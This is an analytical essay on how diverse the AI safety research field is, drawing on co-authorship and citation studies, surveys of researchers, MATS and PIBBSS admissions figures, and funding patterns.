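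In Galison's smallest example, from around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists both calculated how many curves of a certain kind could be drawn on a surface. Neither group understood the other's methods, and their answers differed until the mathematicians found an error in their computer program and got the physicists' figure of 317,206,375. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

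This is an attractive model for a pluralistic field because it lets people cooperate without first settling their disagreements. For example, an academic who wants to understand how neural networks work and a company that wants to prevent jailbreaks could write a useful paper together without agreeing on whether superintelligence is close.

However, co-authorship is weak evidence for the trading-zone idea. The network records joint papers, not money, computing power or legitimacy, and it doesn't show whether co-authors understood their joint paper differently. The importance of people who change jobs could count against the idea. If the same researchers move easily between Berkeley and DeepMind, people at the two institutions may share one research culture despite having different employers. Trade also changed the groups Galison studied. Physicists who worked with radio engineers on wartime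 radar took the engineers' methods back into the most abstract parts of their theory, even though the physicists had more prestige and controlled the programme. To test the trading-zone idea, researchers would need to follow particular collaborations and ask what each side wanted, gave up and learned.

### The commenters' objections

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the fellowship programme MATS, commented that 200 papers seemed few. MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and Kidd estimated that adding the papers listed by similar programmes and non-profits would bring the total to 400 or 500. His objection is reasonable, though he has an interest in how prominent MATS looks. Another commenter recommended a much larger and less selective corpus. The students agreed that this would be an important check and said they planned to do it eventually. They had avoided keyword searches because they feared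 distorting the picture of a fragmented, interdisciplinary field.

Kidd also suggested that the missing programmes might explain why universities appear so central. Fellowship programmes use mentors from other institutions, so a paper that began at a non-profit can carry a professor's university affiliation. The students accepted that the universities' centrality could be an artefact, added that fellows might list their graduate schools, and promised to check how common both practices were. If much of that centrality comes from projects that non-profits organised, the study gives more support than it first appears to for Transformer's side of the insularity dispute, which describes an ecosystem outside the universities.

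A commenter called josh l proposed a citation network and noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone had about 5,000 citations on Google Scholar. Thieser replied that citations were harder to interpret than co-authorship, since people cite papers for many reasons, and that adjusting fairly for a paper's age was difficult in such a fast-moving field. Thieser also wanted a comparison case, possibly another area of computer science or research on making AI more capable.

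### A canon and its omissions

Of josh l's objections, the most important for pluralism is that the corpus reflects what LessWrong, CHAI, Hendrycks and Barak treat as canonical. Thieser answered that every purposive sample is opinionated and asked for suggestions to balance this one. That is a fair defence of a study of who writes the canon, but critics of the field's narrowness complain mainly about what the canon leaves out. If legal scholars wrote fifty good papers on liability for AI accidents and none of the reading lists included them, the students' network would look the same.

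Comparing the canon with a broader corpus would be a better test of its narrowness than adding neglected papers to the list, which would make the result depend on the students' judgement of what to include. Suppose a broad search finds 1,000 safety papers, 700 on alignment and 300 on governance, while the canon has 190 on alignment and 10 on governance. The Gini-Simpson index is 0.42 for the broad corpus and about 0.10 for the canon. That difference would be evidence of a narrow canon, and repeating the comparison for different years would show whether it was becoming less narrow. The students' maps combine eleven years of papers, so they can't show a trend.

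Even in a complete corpus, the mixing of sectors would not measure intellectual diversity. When a computer scientist at Berkeley writes with a computer scientist at DeepMind, the paper links a university to a company but brings in no new discipline. A paper by a philosopher and a computer scientist who are both at Oxford does mix disciplines, but it adds no link between institutions. The study of sensor network research avoided this problem by calculating separate coefficients for university and department. The students could similarly record each author's department or doctoral subject, which would show whether the people who connect universities with companies also connect different ways of thinking.

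## Citations from AI research to the social sciences

Co-authorship data miss the ideas that safety researchers borrow from psychology, sociology, economics, law or philosophy through reading alone, but reference lists often record them. No citation study seems to isolate AI safety, though. The closest ones cover AI as a whole, natural language processing (NLP) or research on large language models, and their results may not hold for AI safety. Broader definitions of the field include both philosophical arguments about superintelligence and statistical work on outliers, whose reference lists probably have little in common.

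### What a citation can and cannot show

Neither co-authorship study used citations. Roytburg and Miller argued that citation data are noisy, are an imperfect signal of how people receive one another's ideas, and have a direction, which complicates any measure of separation between two communities. Thieser explained that citations are ambiguous and hard to adjust for a paper's age, and that the Columbia students were more interested in who collaborates than in who influences whom.

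These are good reasons to study collaboration through co-authorship, but some of them matter less for studying borrowing between fields. It helps that citations have a direction, because a psychologist citing AI research is not evidence that AI researchers read psychology. Age is also less of a problem, because a paper's reference list is complete when it is published, whereas counts of citations received favour older papers, which have had more time to be cited.

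A more serious problem with citation counts is that people may cite a work because they built on it, because they disagree with it, or because they needed a formula from it. Suppose an alignment paper with 40 references replaces one of its computer science references with Jacob Cohen's 1960 article on kappa, a measure of agreement. Databases class that article as psychology, so the paper's share of psychology references would rise by 2.5 percentage points even if it used only Cohen's formula.

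| Field | Original list | Revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 36 (90%) | 35 (87.5%) |
| Mathematics | 2 (5%) | 2 (5%) |
| Philosophy | 2 (5%) | 2 (5%) |
| Psychology | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.185 | 0.229 |

The diversity score rises by almost a quarter, although nothing in the paper depends on a finding about the human mind. The score would have risen by the same amount if the design of the whole experiment had come from one study of child development. The index also does not account for which field dominates. A list with 36 references to psychology, two to mathematics and two to philosophy would score 0.185, the same as the original list.

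*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes Roytburg and Miller's result as "citation homophily" and uses it to argue that conferences should have separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. But the result is about co-authorship, and researchers who rarely write together might still be able to review each other's papers. Citation counts would not reveal this mistake, because they would include the paper's citation of Roytburg and Miller like any other.

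Language models may be making citations harder to interpret. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) removed citations from 1,746 NLP conference papers and had six models write replacements. The models cited less critically than the human authors had, and they favoured popular and older papers. They also chose authors who were further from the citing authors in a co-authorship network. If many researchers let models choose their references, a field could start to look less insular without anyone reading more widely. The experiment did not measure how researchers use models in practice, so it does not show how far this has already happened.

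### AI and natural language processing

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers the longest period, tracking AI research from 1950 onwards in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications and citations. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. *evolution of AI*, a summary on co-author Iyad Rahwan's website, adds that AI researchers came to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

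The study also looked at how the social and behavioural sciences cite AI research, and found that they were not keeping up with its volume. Frank's *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* reports that companies were replacing universities as the central hubs of AI research, and that social scientists were less likely to cite papers by company researchers. Companies also produced many of the papers in the Columbia students' canon, but the 2019 study can't show whether social scientists overlook those too. It also ended before chatbots drew many more social scientists to AI.

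The most detailed numbers are about NLP. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) analysed about 77,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. These papers made 3.1 million citations and received 1.8 million. Wahle and colleagues identified the discipline of each citing or cited paper using labels from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine whose classifier sorts papers into 23 fields with 86% accuracy. When a paper had several labels, they counted one citation for each label.

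About 82% of the citations from NLP papers went to computer science, 7.6% to linguistics, 2.8% to mathematics, 2.6% to psychology and 1.0% to sociology. The share for computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Among citations to other disciplines, the share for linguistics fell after 2000, while the shares for mathematics and psychology rose.

Wahle and colleagues also found that NLP's share of citations to psychology was 5.0 percentage points below the average of all 23 fields, which implies an average of about 7.6%. This gap probably overstates somewhat how little NLP cites psychology, because the average includes psychology papers, which heavily cite other psychology papers. If half of the citations from psychology papers went to psychology, this alone would add about 2.2 points to the average.

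The Citation Field Diversity Index measures the spread of citations across fields. It is the Gini-Simpson index, calculated from each field's share of the citations. The paper's abstract reports that the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but the body of the article gives 0.31 as the score for incoming citations, which show who cites NLP. The index for outgoing citations, which show what NLP borrows from other fields, fell by 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020. This implies a drop from roughly 0.60 to 0.42.

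The figure of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with the citation shares. If 83% of citations in 2020 went to computer science, the index can't have been higher than $1 - 0.83^2$, or about 0.31, however evenly the rest were spread across other fields. Similarly, Wahle and colleagues report 0.57 for the whole period, but their percentages give about 0.32. They may have counted or averaged in a way that the article does not describe. The shares are probably more reliable than the index, and they also show that citations to other fields declined as a share of the total.

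Wahle and colleagues describe NLP as increasingly insular, partly because NLP papers cite other NLP papers more than they used to. The share of such citations rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. This rise may partly reflect the field's age, since a young field has little literature of its own to cite, and by 2022 NLP had only reached the average for all fields. Wahle and colleagues reply that other fields have grown without the same trend. This is some evidence against the explanation, but most of those fields were already large in 1980. AI safety is even younger than NLP, so its researchers would probably cite one another more each year even if their interest in philosophy or law stayed the same. A citation study of AI safety would need to compare it with other fields of a similar age.

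A newer study, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that five subfields, including NLP, had come to rely more on outside disciplines and less on their own literature. The two studies use different papers, periods and indicators, so both could be right. Relying more on outside disciplines also doesn't necessarily mean citing more social science, since a computer vision researcher might cite radiology instead.

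### Psychology in language model research

*The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked at how language model research cites psychology. It started from 25,843 papers at seven leading AI venues, almost all from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 3,962 mentioned language models in the title or abstract, and 1,006 of those (about 25%) cited at least one work that Semantic Scholar labelled as psychology and not also as computer science. Together, these 1,006 papers cited 2,544 psychology works.

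Kappa is a realistic example of a passing citation, since Cohen's article is among the ten psychology works that these papers cited most. The ten also include Joseph Fleiss's extension of kappa to more than two annotators, Charles Spearman's work on correlation and Rensis Likert's on rating scales. These four works describe measurement tools that researchers in almost any discipline might use. Another three of the ten are about theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, and citations of these are more likely to reflect an interest in psychology itself.

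Jiang and colleagues also counted citations by theory. They used a language model to label each psychology work with the theories it involved, and counted every AI paper that cited the work towards those theories. Dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast intuition from slow reasoning, had the most citations, with 434, and theory of mind had 309. Classical test theory, which treats a test score as a true score plus an error, had 145. But they found that few researchers modelled the error as the theory requires, and that many followed the theory only implicitly, by averaging a model's scores on a range of questions. The 145 citations are therefore weak evidence that AI researchers have taken up ideas from the theory of testing.

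They then read how papers used theory of mind and found four recurring problems. Some researchers stretch the concept too far, for example by treating a test of whether a model understands that someone has a false belief about the world as equivalent to the harder test of whether it understands one person's belief about another person's belief. Some cite only the most famous studies, such as a 1978 article on chimpanzees, when later research on how the ability develops in children would suit their question better. Others misstate what a study found or ignore the debate about it. Many rely on other AI papers' summaries and never cite the original psychology.

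Citation counts can understate borrowing as well as overstate it, because AI researchers sometimes cite another AI paper instead of the social science work it drew on. If an AI researcher adapts a false-belief task from psychology and fifty others cite only that researcher's paper, psychology has influenced fifty-one papers but appears in one reference list. Jiang and colleagues give examples of these problems but do not count how often each occurs, so it is unclear which error is larger.

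They also report that citations to psychology grew quickly from mid-2023 and more slowly by late 2024. The number of papers on language models was rising rapidly over this period, so the growth in total citations does not show that the average paper drew more on psychology.

Citations to a discipline can also be concentrated on a few works. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) examined research on making AI systems' decisions understandable and found that a short list of philosophy papers received 32% of the citations from computer science papers in this area to philosophy. Philosophy's share of citations would be the same whether hundreds of researchers all cited the same few philosophers or each cited different ones, but in the second case they would be drawing on a much wider range of ideas.

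Social scientists may make up a shrinking share of AI researchers who publish papers, even as citations to social science grow. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) analysed 101,919 AI papers posted to arXiv between 2014 and 2024. It used a classifier to find sentences about ethical values or social problems, such as fairness, safety, healthcare and misinformation, and inferred each author's discipline from their earlier publications. Teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities, but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine, wrote 25.7% of these sentences in 2014 and 3.8% in 2024. The share from teams of only computer scientists and engineers rose from 49.0% to 71.2%.

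The teams with social scientists or humanists still devoted more of each paper to these subjects, 20.9% of sentences compared with 7.8% for the all-technical teams. Their share fell because they wrote a declining share of the papers and because computer scientists took up more social questions themselves. Markus and colleagues suggest that the rise of computational social science, which combines the two kinds of training, may be part of the explanation. Their data cover authors but not references, so they don't show how much sociology a computer scientist has read. Markus and colleagues also treat safety as one of many social concerns, so the result is not specific to AI safety.

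### How alignment papers justify what counts as good behaviour

Reading papers by hand avoids some of the ambiguity of citations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) uses this method to score the philosophical position on value in each of 94 influential alignment papers. The sample grew from four highly cited papers, all closely connected with training AI systems on human preferences. It is therefore good for studying the assumptions behind that approach, but it probably leaves out much of the work on governance and on the conceptual foundations of alignment.

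Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, asked more directly whether researchers use social theory. They define sociotechnical alignment as the problem of making AI systems behave in socially desirable ways, such as being fair and respectful. Researchers who work on this must decide what counts as desirable and for whom, questions that social scientists and philosophers have long studied.

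One study began with 37,260 abstracts in the ACL Anthology from 2022 to 2025 and kept the 1,089 that matched at least two keywords, such as "alignment", "moral" and "preferences". Removing clusters on unrelated topics, such as medical language processing and code generation, left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts of these papers and judged 497 to be about alignment. Of those, 281 had a sociotechnical focus and dealt with text.

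The annotators also noted what behaviour each paper was trying to produce. The most common label was "underspecified", meaning that the abstract did not make this clear. An algorithm then sorted the papers into ten topics, which Dönmez and Falenska grouped into seven approaches:

| Approach to alignment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning from and optimising for preferences | 75 |
| Values, morals and culture | 66 |
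| Bias and fairness | 45 |
| Safety constraints | 32 |
| Personalisation | 25 |
| Several languages | 21 |
| Factual reliability and consistency | 17 |

In the largest group, researchers mostly use ratings in place of a theory of what is desirable. People compare two answers from a chatbot, the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, and nobody has to explain why one answer is better. The papers on safety constraints usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Dönmez and Falenska found that the researchers often take their standard of harm from an existing dataset without checking whether it suits the people who will use the system.

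Social theory should matter most in papers on values, morals and culture, and Dönmez and Falenska read all 66 of them closely. They name 24 that ground these concepts in an established theory, 8 that point to a theory but define the concept in their own way, and 34 that define it loosely. They do not give totals for these groups, but the papers they name add up to 66, so the lists are probably close to complete. On that count, slightly over a third use an established theory and about half have no clear theoretical basis.

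Papers on morals are grounded in theory more often than papers on values or culture. Among the papers on morals, 11 are grounded in theory and 10 are loose, compared with 7 and 14 for values and 6 and 10 for culture. Researchers who study morals can use existing tools such as Moral Foundations Theory, which describes basic moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, and comes with a questionnaire. In the looser papers, "values" can mean anything from a ranked list of rules to a pattern in a model's internal activity.

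Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers say what behaviour they want, whose judgements it reflects and which theory supports the choice. They think developers should not describe a model trained only on preference ratings as aligned with human values without further argument. This seems right, because people may prefer a flattering answer to an honest one while still valuing honesty. But they accept that social theory can clarify only how to define and measure values, not which values a system should follow. Researchers can also name a theory without using it carefully, as Jiang and colleagues show with examples from theory of mind.

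Dönmez and Falenska selected the 281 papers because they address social questions, so purely technical alignment papers probably use social theory less often. But the sample comes from the ACL Anthology, which contains none of the forum posts and few of the governance papers in which safety researchers discuss philosophy, law and economics at length. The search also left out the keyword "norm" because it returned too many irrelevant papers, so it may have missed some papers that draw on sociology and use that word instead of "value" or "moral".

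## Backgrounds of researchers, trainees and grant recipients

Surveys, training programmes and funders have published a good deal about AI safety researchers' age, gender, degree level and finances, but much less about what they studied. The clearest breakdown by discipline covers only 20 people. Reference lists can show that a researcher has read some psychology, but not whether anyone in the field has a degree in it.

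### A survey of 125 alignment researchers

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. The three worked for AE Studio, a company that pursues what it considers neglected approaches to alignment, and recruited almost all of the respondents by posting on LessWrong.

Most respondents were under 30, and about 40% had been involved in alignment for at least two years. About 55% described themselves as politically progressive to some extent, and only four people described themselves as conservative. The summary says men outnumbered women by about 9 to 1, while a heading says the sample was 84% male. Both could be right if, for example, 9% were women and 7% gave another answer or none.

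More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field, which was more support than they had expected from their colleagues. In the comments under the longer version of the write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio listed disciplines that people had mentioned, including cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy. But few respondents had practical suggestions for bringing these disciplines in.

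According to AE Studio's summary of the written answers, some respondents shared the critics' complaint, describing the community as "small, insular, and overly influenced by a few thought leaders". The company had a language model condense the answers and did not report how many people said this, so the complaint is hard to weigh. Respondents generally doubted that current research covered the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio has an interest in that result because it works on neglected approaches, but it released the anonymised answers so that others could check its analysis.

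AE Studio doesn't report in its write-up what the 125 respondents had studied. It asked them whether alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or something similar, and reports that women were slightly less likely than men to think so. The answers don't show how many respondents had such a background themselves.

One commenter abandoned the survey because it was long, and expected those who finished it to be more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and respondents came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. So the sample included many working researchers, though one respondent was enough for an organisation to be listed.

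The donations AE Studio offered as an incentive give some support to the commenter. The company gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, defined as an alignment researcher with current grant funding. Of the 93 donations, 63 went to AI Safety Camp and MATS, two programmes that train newcomers. Respondents may have chosen these programmes because they had recently attended them, or because they thought the programmes needed money. The 93 donations may also undercount eligible respondents, since AE Studio announced in *Survey for alignment researchers!* that it would not donate for answers received after 9 March.

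The sample was large compared with the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. If there were around 450 in 2024, AE Studio may have reached over a quarter of them, although some respondents probably worked part-time. A sample of this size can still be unrepresentative, and a legal scholar who works on AI liability and never reads LessWrong, for example, had almost no chance of being included.

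The same analysis estimates that non-technical AI safety work grew from about 100 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 500 in 2025, raising its share of the field from 25% to 45%. The Gini-Simpson index rose from 0.38 to 0.50, the maximum for two categories. This is some of the better evidence that the field has broadened, because it covers two dates and measures balance as well as variety. But the figures are one analyst's estimates, and they describe people's work rather than their training. For example, a computer scientist who moves from writing code to writing policy papers raises the index without bringing in a new discipline.

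### Surveys since 2024

Newer surveys have mostly covered beliefs. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected responses from 59 people in February 2026, before a summit on existential security. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, with the middle half of answers between 14% and 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices.

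This result differs from AE Studio's, in which researchers were most enthusiastic about interpretability and model evaluations, but the two are compatible. AE Studio asked technical researchers which technical approaches were promising, while the summit survey asked leaders where additional resources should go.

The 59 respondents are also a poor sample for measuring disagreement in the field. A commenter argued that the organisers had chosen guests who largely shared one cluster of views, representing perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One organiser accepted that the group was heavily selected, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The wide range of estimates therefore probably understates the disagreement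 in the field. The published results do not include respondents' academic backgrounds.

### Applicants and fellows at MATS

Training programmes know a lot about the people entering the field because they collect applications. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. MATS (2026) compares its last five cohorts in an unsigned analysis. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicants' degree levels, and MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives their gender from the winter of 2024–25 onwards:

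| Cohort | Applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% | 29% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The fall in doctorates to 8% is probably an error, because the percentages for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, while those for every other cohort add up to about 100%. The share with doctorates would have continued to rise only if more than four fifths of the missing quarter had them. The analysis also describes applicants as becoming less formally credentialed, but its table shows the opposite for the four cohorts before 2026.

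Among the 54% to 62% of applicants whose gender MATS recorded, the share of women rose in every cohort. In the comments under AE Studio's post, MATS reported 4.6 male applicants for every woman in the winter of 2023–24, or about 18% women. The ratio for mentors in that cohort was 12 to 1. AE Studio's ratio of 9 to 1 therefore probably described established researchers better than the people about to join them.

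A change in gender balance doesn't automatically bring a change in ideas, as Rolin and colleagues note about demographic diversity in general. At MATS, though, gender and research interests seem somewhat connected. Among 719 applicants to the summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 cohorts who gave their gender, interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour) leaned most towards men, and interest in AI governance leaned most towards women.

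None of these figures shows what applicants studied, and neither do the published results of MATS's alumni surveys. In 2024, MATS surveyed 72 alumni, or 46% of those from its first four programmes. According to figures on Longterm Wiki that appear to come from this survey, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40% and a doctorate for 20%. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked 123 alumni about their employers, publications and funding. This later survey was voluntary and attracted mainly successful alumni.

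The selection process is more informative about disciplines. For its empirical track in summer 2026, MATS combined scores for research skills ($R$), technical execution ($T$) and soft skills ($S$):

$$0.50\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

The multiplier $m$ is 1 if an applicant's experience is directly relevant to the chosen projects, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. Half of the technical score comes from machine learning engineering, and the rest comes from software engineering and mathematics.

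Suppose a neuroscientist whose experience counts as distant scores 9 out of 10 for research skills, and a machine learning student with directly relevant experience scores 6. Both score 6 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills. The student ranks higher, with 6.15 points to the neuroscientist's 5.85. Without the multiplier, the neuroscientist would have been ahead by 1.5 points. An applicant with distant experience can never get more credit for research skills than a directly relevant applicant who scores 6.

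This is a sensible way to choose people for a short programme that expects them to run experiments almost immediately. It also makes entry harder for researchers from distant disciplines, even excellent ones. It is unclear how much harder, because relevance depends on the projects an applicant chooses. For example, a psychologist who applies to study how people respond to chatbots could count as directly relevant. The formula also does not apply to MATS's separate tracks for policy, technical governance and theory.

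Those tracks are part of an attempt to widen the programme. After the winter of 2023–24, MATS said it would reduce the dominance of interpretability and support mentors in governance. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations. The range of topics has grown, but a list of tracks doesn't show how many fellows each one takes.

MATS has been less open to a wide range of beliefs about the risks. It tells applicants that it wants people who are committed to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and already familiar with the arguments about them. Its admissions analysis recommends keeping a "ToC alignment score", apparently a measure of how well an applicant's theory of change fits the programme's, because it screens people effectively with little effort. When choosing mentors, MATS consults experts with a range of perspectives, but they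 all come from the field of AI existential safety. A programme meant to reduce catastrophic risk has good reason to select people this way, but it means that an increase in fellows from new disciplines would be weak evidence that shared beliefs are becoming less common.

### Fellows from other disciplines

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from other disciplines on purpose. Its organisers hope that people who study intelligent behaviour in brains, ecosystems or economies will notice things about AI that computer scientists miss. PIBBSS published approximate backgrounds for all 20 fellows in its first summer fellowship, in 2022:

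| Background | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | 5 |
| Physics and complex systems | 4 |
| Neuroscience and computational cognitive science | 4 |
| Biology | 3 |
| Economics | 2 |
| Chemistry | 1 |
| Computational social science | 1 |

The Gini-Simpson index for these seven groups is 0.82, close to the maximum of 0.86. The value depends on the categories. Combining physics, biology and chemistry into natural science, and economics and computational social science into social science, leaves four groups and an index of about 0.72.

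Either way the cohort was diverse, but it included only three social scientists. The organisers said they had failed to attract enough people from legal and political theory, institutional economics and sociology, and considered this a missed opportunity. Those disciplines are among the ones AI ethics draws on most. Most participants came from subjects that already use mathematical models or formal arguments, so they were probably closer to computer science than one would expect from the number of disciplines.

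The organisers estimated that 11 to 15 of the fellows gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment, and that 6 to 10 made interesting progress on promising research. Some fellows changed direction or took jobs in the field. Fellows and mentors also formed three to five long-term collaborations, which could eventually appear in a co-authorship network. These are the organisers' own judgements, made soon after the programme, and they acknowledged that it was too early to say how many fellows would stay.

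They also found that people from other disciplines had different publishing habits. Fellows with academic careers tended to aim for papers, while the organisers wanted quicker outputs, such as forum posts, that alignment researchers could discuss. The organisers planned to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives, which might make the programme more productive but could also favour people willing to leave their original discipline.

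A diverse intake does not guarantee diverse research. In a review of the 2024 fellowship, clem acs reported that more senior fellows had produced more complete work, including advances in mechanistic interpretability, already one of the field's most popular subjects. The organisers planned to restore a better balance between research directions, which they considered the programme's usual strength. If everyone in a cohort like that of 2022 worked on interpretability, the index would be 0 by topic even though it would still be 0.82 by discipline of training.

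PIBBSS is also small. Twenty fellows equal 5% of the roughly 400 people estimated to have worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, and not all of the fellows stayed. The programme shows that people from philosophy and biology can enter the field, but a few cohorts of this size would barely change the field's mix of backgrounds.

### Grants and the people who make them

Much of the money for AI safety outside the large companies comes from philanthropists. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to an article in Transformer, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what the grantmaker calls "navigating transformative AI". The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, but still attributes some of the field's insularity to the close ties between funders and researchers.

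The $205 million went to non-profits, universities and individual researchers. The article doesn't break this sum down by type of recipient or by discipline. It also gives no total for the field, so although the figure shows that Coefficient Giving is a very large funder, we can't calculate its share of AI safety funding from the article.

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in new projects and individuals. EA Funds, which ran it, announced in August 2026 that the fund was closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. The average grant was about $43,000. Coefficient Giving's $205 million is nearly six times the fund's total and covers a much shorter period.

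EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. The new fund has promised quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause area, size and other categories, but the categories it has announced do not include recipients' disciplines. Cause areas such as technical safety and governance would show what the fund pays people to study, but not their disciplines, since a lawyer and a computer scientist could both receive money for governance.

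EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that few other organisations made AI safety grants when the LTFF started in 2017, and that several now have large programmes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to enter the field, lists four funders, including Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's grant programme, the Alignment Project, is a useful comparison because the institute is part of a government and does not depend on donors from effective altruism. If its grantees came from a noticeably wider range of disciplines than Coefficient Giving's, that would suggest that private funders were missing capable people.

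Different funders can rely on the same people's judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on part-time managers who spent most of their time doing the kinds of work they funded. It is now distributing part of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform where evaluators rank projects and each funder decides which evaluators to trust. The platform's first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who is also Coefficient Giving's main funder. If three donors give $5 million each and all follow the same two evaluators, two people choose the projects for all $15 million.

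An advantage of this arrangement is that people who know a field well can recognise good work that outsiders would miss. The arrangement also makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. A commenter on the announcement expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of those who allocate the money, and thought this was acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

### Classification by degree, department or topic

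A grant recipient's degree, department and project topic can each be in a different discipline, so even complete grant records would not be enough to determine how diverse the recipients are.

The field a grant is assigned to can depend on whether it is classified by department, method, topic or funder. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a Vanier Canada Graduate Scholarship supported their first author, who ran a 2026 study of experts' views on research with human participants. The whole team is based in computer or information science departments, but the study used social science methods (interviews and a survey), and its topic is closest to the sociology of science. The scholarship came through Canada's research council for natural sciences and engineering, so an analyst who classified grants by funding body would probably call it engineering.

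Coefficient Giving's support for Transformer is difficult to classify for another reason. The grant is for work on AI, but the recipients are journalists and have no academic department. Whether it increases the intellectual diversity of AI safety depends on whether a publication about the field counts as part of it. The funder's category includes Transformer, but a review of research papers would not.

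Grants to training programmes are harder still to analyse. Transformer reports that a small group of donors close to effective altruism funds MATS. A database could record a grant to MATS as one award to one AI safety organisation, although the programme supports about 120 fellows in each cohort. A grant of the same size to PIBBSS could look identical in the database, even if its fellows included philosophers and biologists. An analyst would have to identify the fellows each grant supported before calculating a diversity index.

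Individual careers can be just as hard to classify. According to MATS, one of its research managers in London studied materials science at Oxford and then worked as an actuary for ten years. This person would fall under engineering or physical science by degree, but under insurance by career. Their career is probably more relevant to how they think about risk, but academic databases rarely record it. Degree data would also not distinguish a philosopher who retrained as a programmer ten years ago from one who still publishes on ethics.

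Degrees are probably the best classification for testing whether the field recruits from a narrow range of subjects, and research topics are best for testing whether it works on a narrow range of problems. An analyst with data on both can also check whether people from new disciplines keep working on different questions or gradually move to the field's existing ones.

### A dominant funder and similar recipients

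Concentrated funding and narrow thinking are separate, though critics often treat the first as evidence of the second. If a single donor had paid for the whole 2022 PIBBSS fellowship, the Gini-Simpson index of funders would be 0, but the index of fellows' disciplines would still be 0.82. Twenty donors could also each pay for one machine learning graduate to work on interpretability, which would make the funding diverse but not the disciplines.

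Some evidence also suggests that the main funder's priorities differ from those of the movement it comes from. Alongside its alignment survey, AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, although they expected other effective altruists to rank AI risk first. Only about 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. AE Studio suggested that large funders such as Open Philanthropy cared more about existential risk than the average member did. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages are uncertain, but the results are a reason not to infer grant recipients' beliefs from a funder's.

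Researchers would need to compare applicants with grant recipients before they could link concentrated funding to similarity among recipients. MATS's figures allow this kind of comparison for gender. Across the four cohorts with data, 194 of 2,376 male applicants (8.2%) and 77 of 989 female applicants (7.8%) met the mentors' standard. The rates are almost equal, so there are fewer women among successful applicants mainly because fewer women apply. If a funder published the same figures for computer scientists and social scientists, they would show whether it rejected social scientists more often or received few applications from them.

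Suppose a funder receives 80 applications from computer scientists and 20 from social scientists. If it funds 16 computer scientists and 4 social scientists, it accepts 20% of each group, and the imbalance already existed among the applicants. If it funds 19 computer scientists and 1 social scientist, it accepts about 24% and 5% respectively. That difference would be a reason to examine how the funder judges applications, although it could also come from the quality of the proposals.

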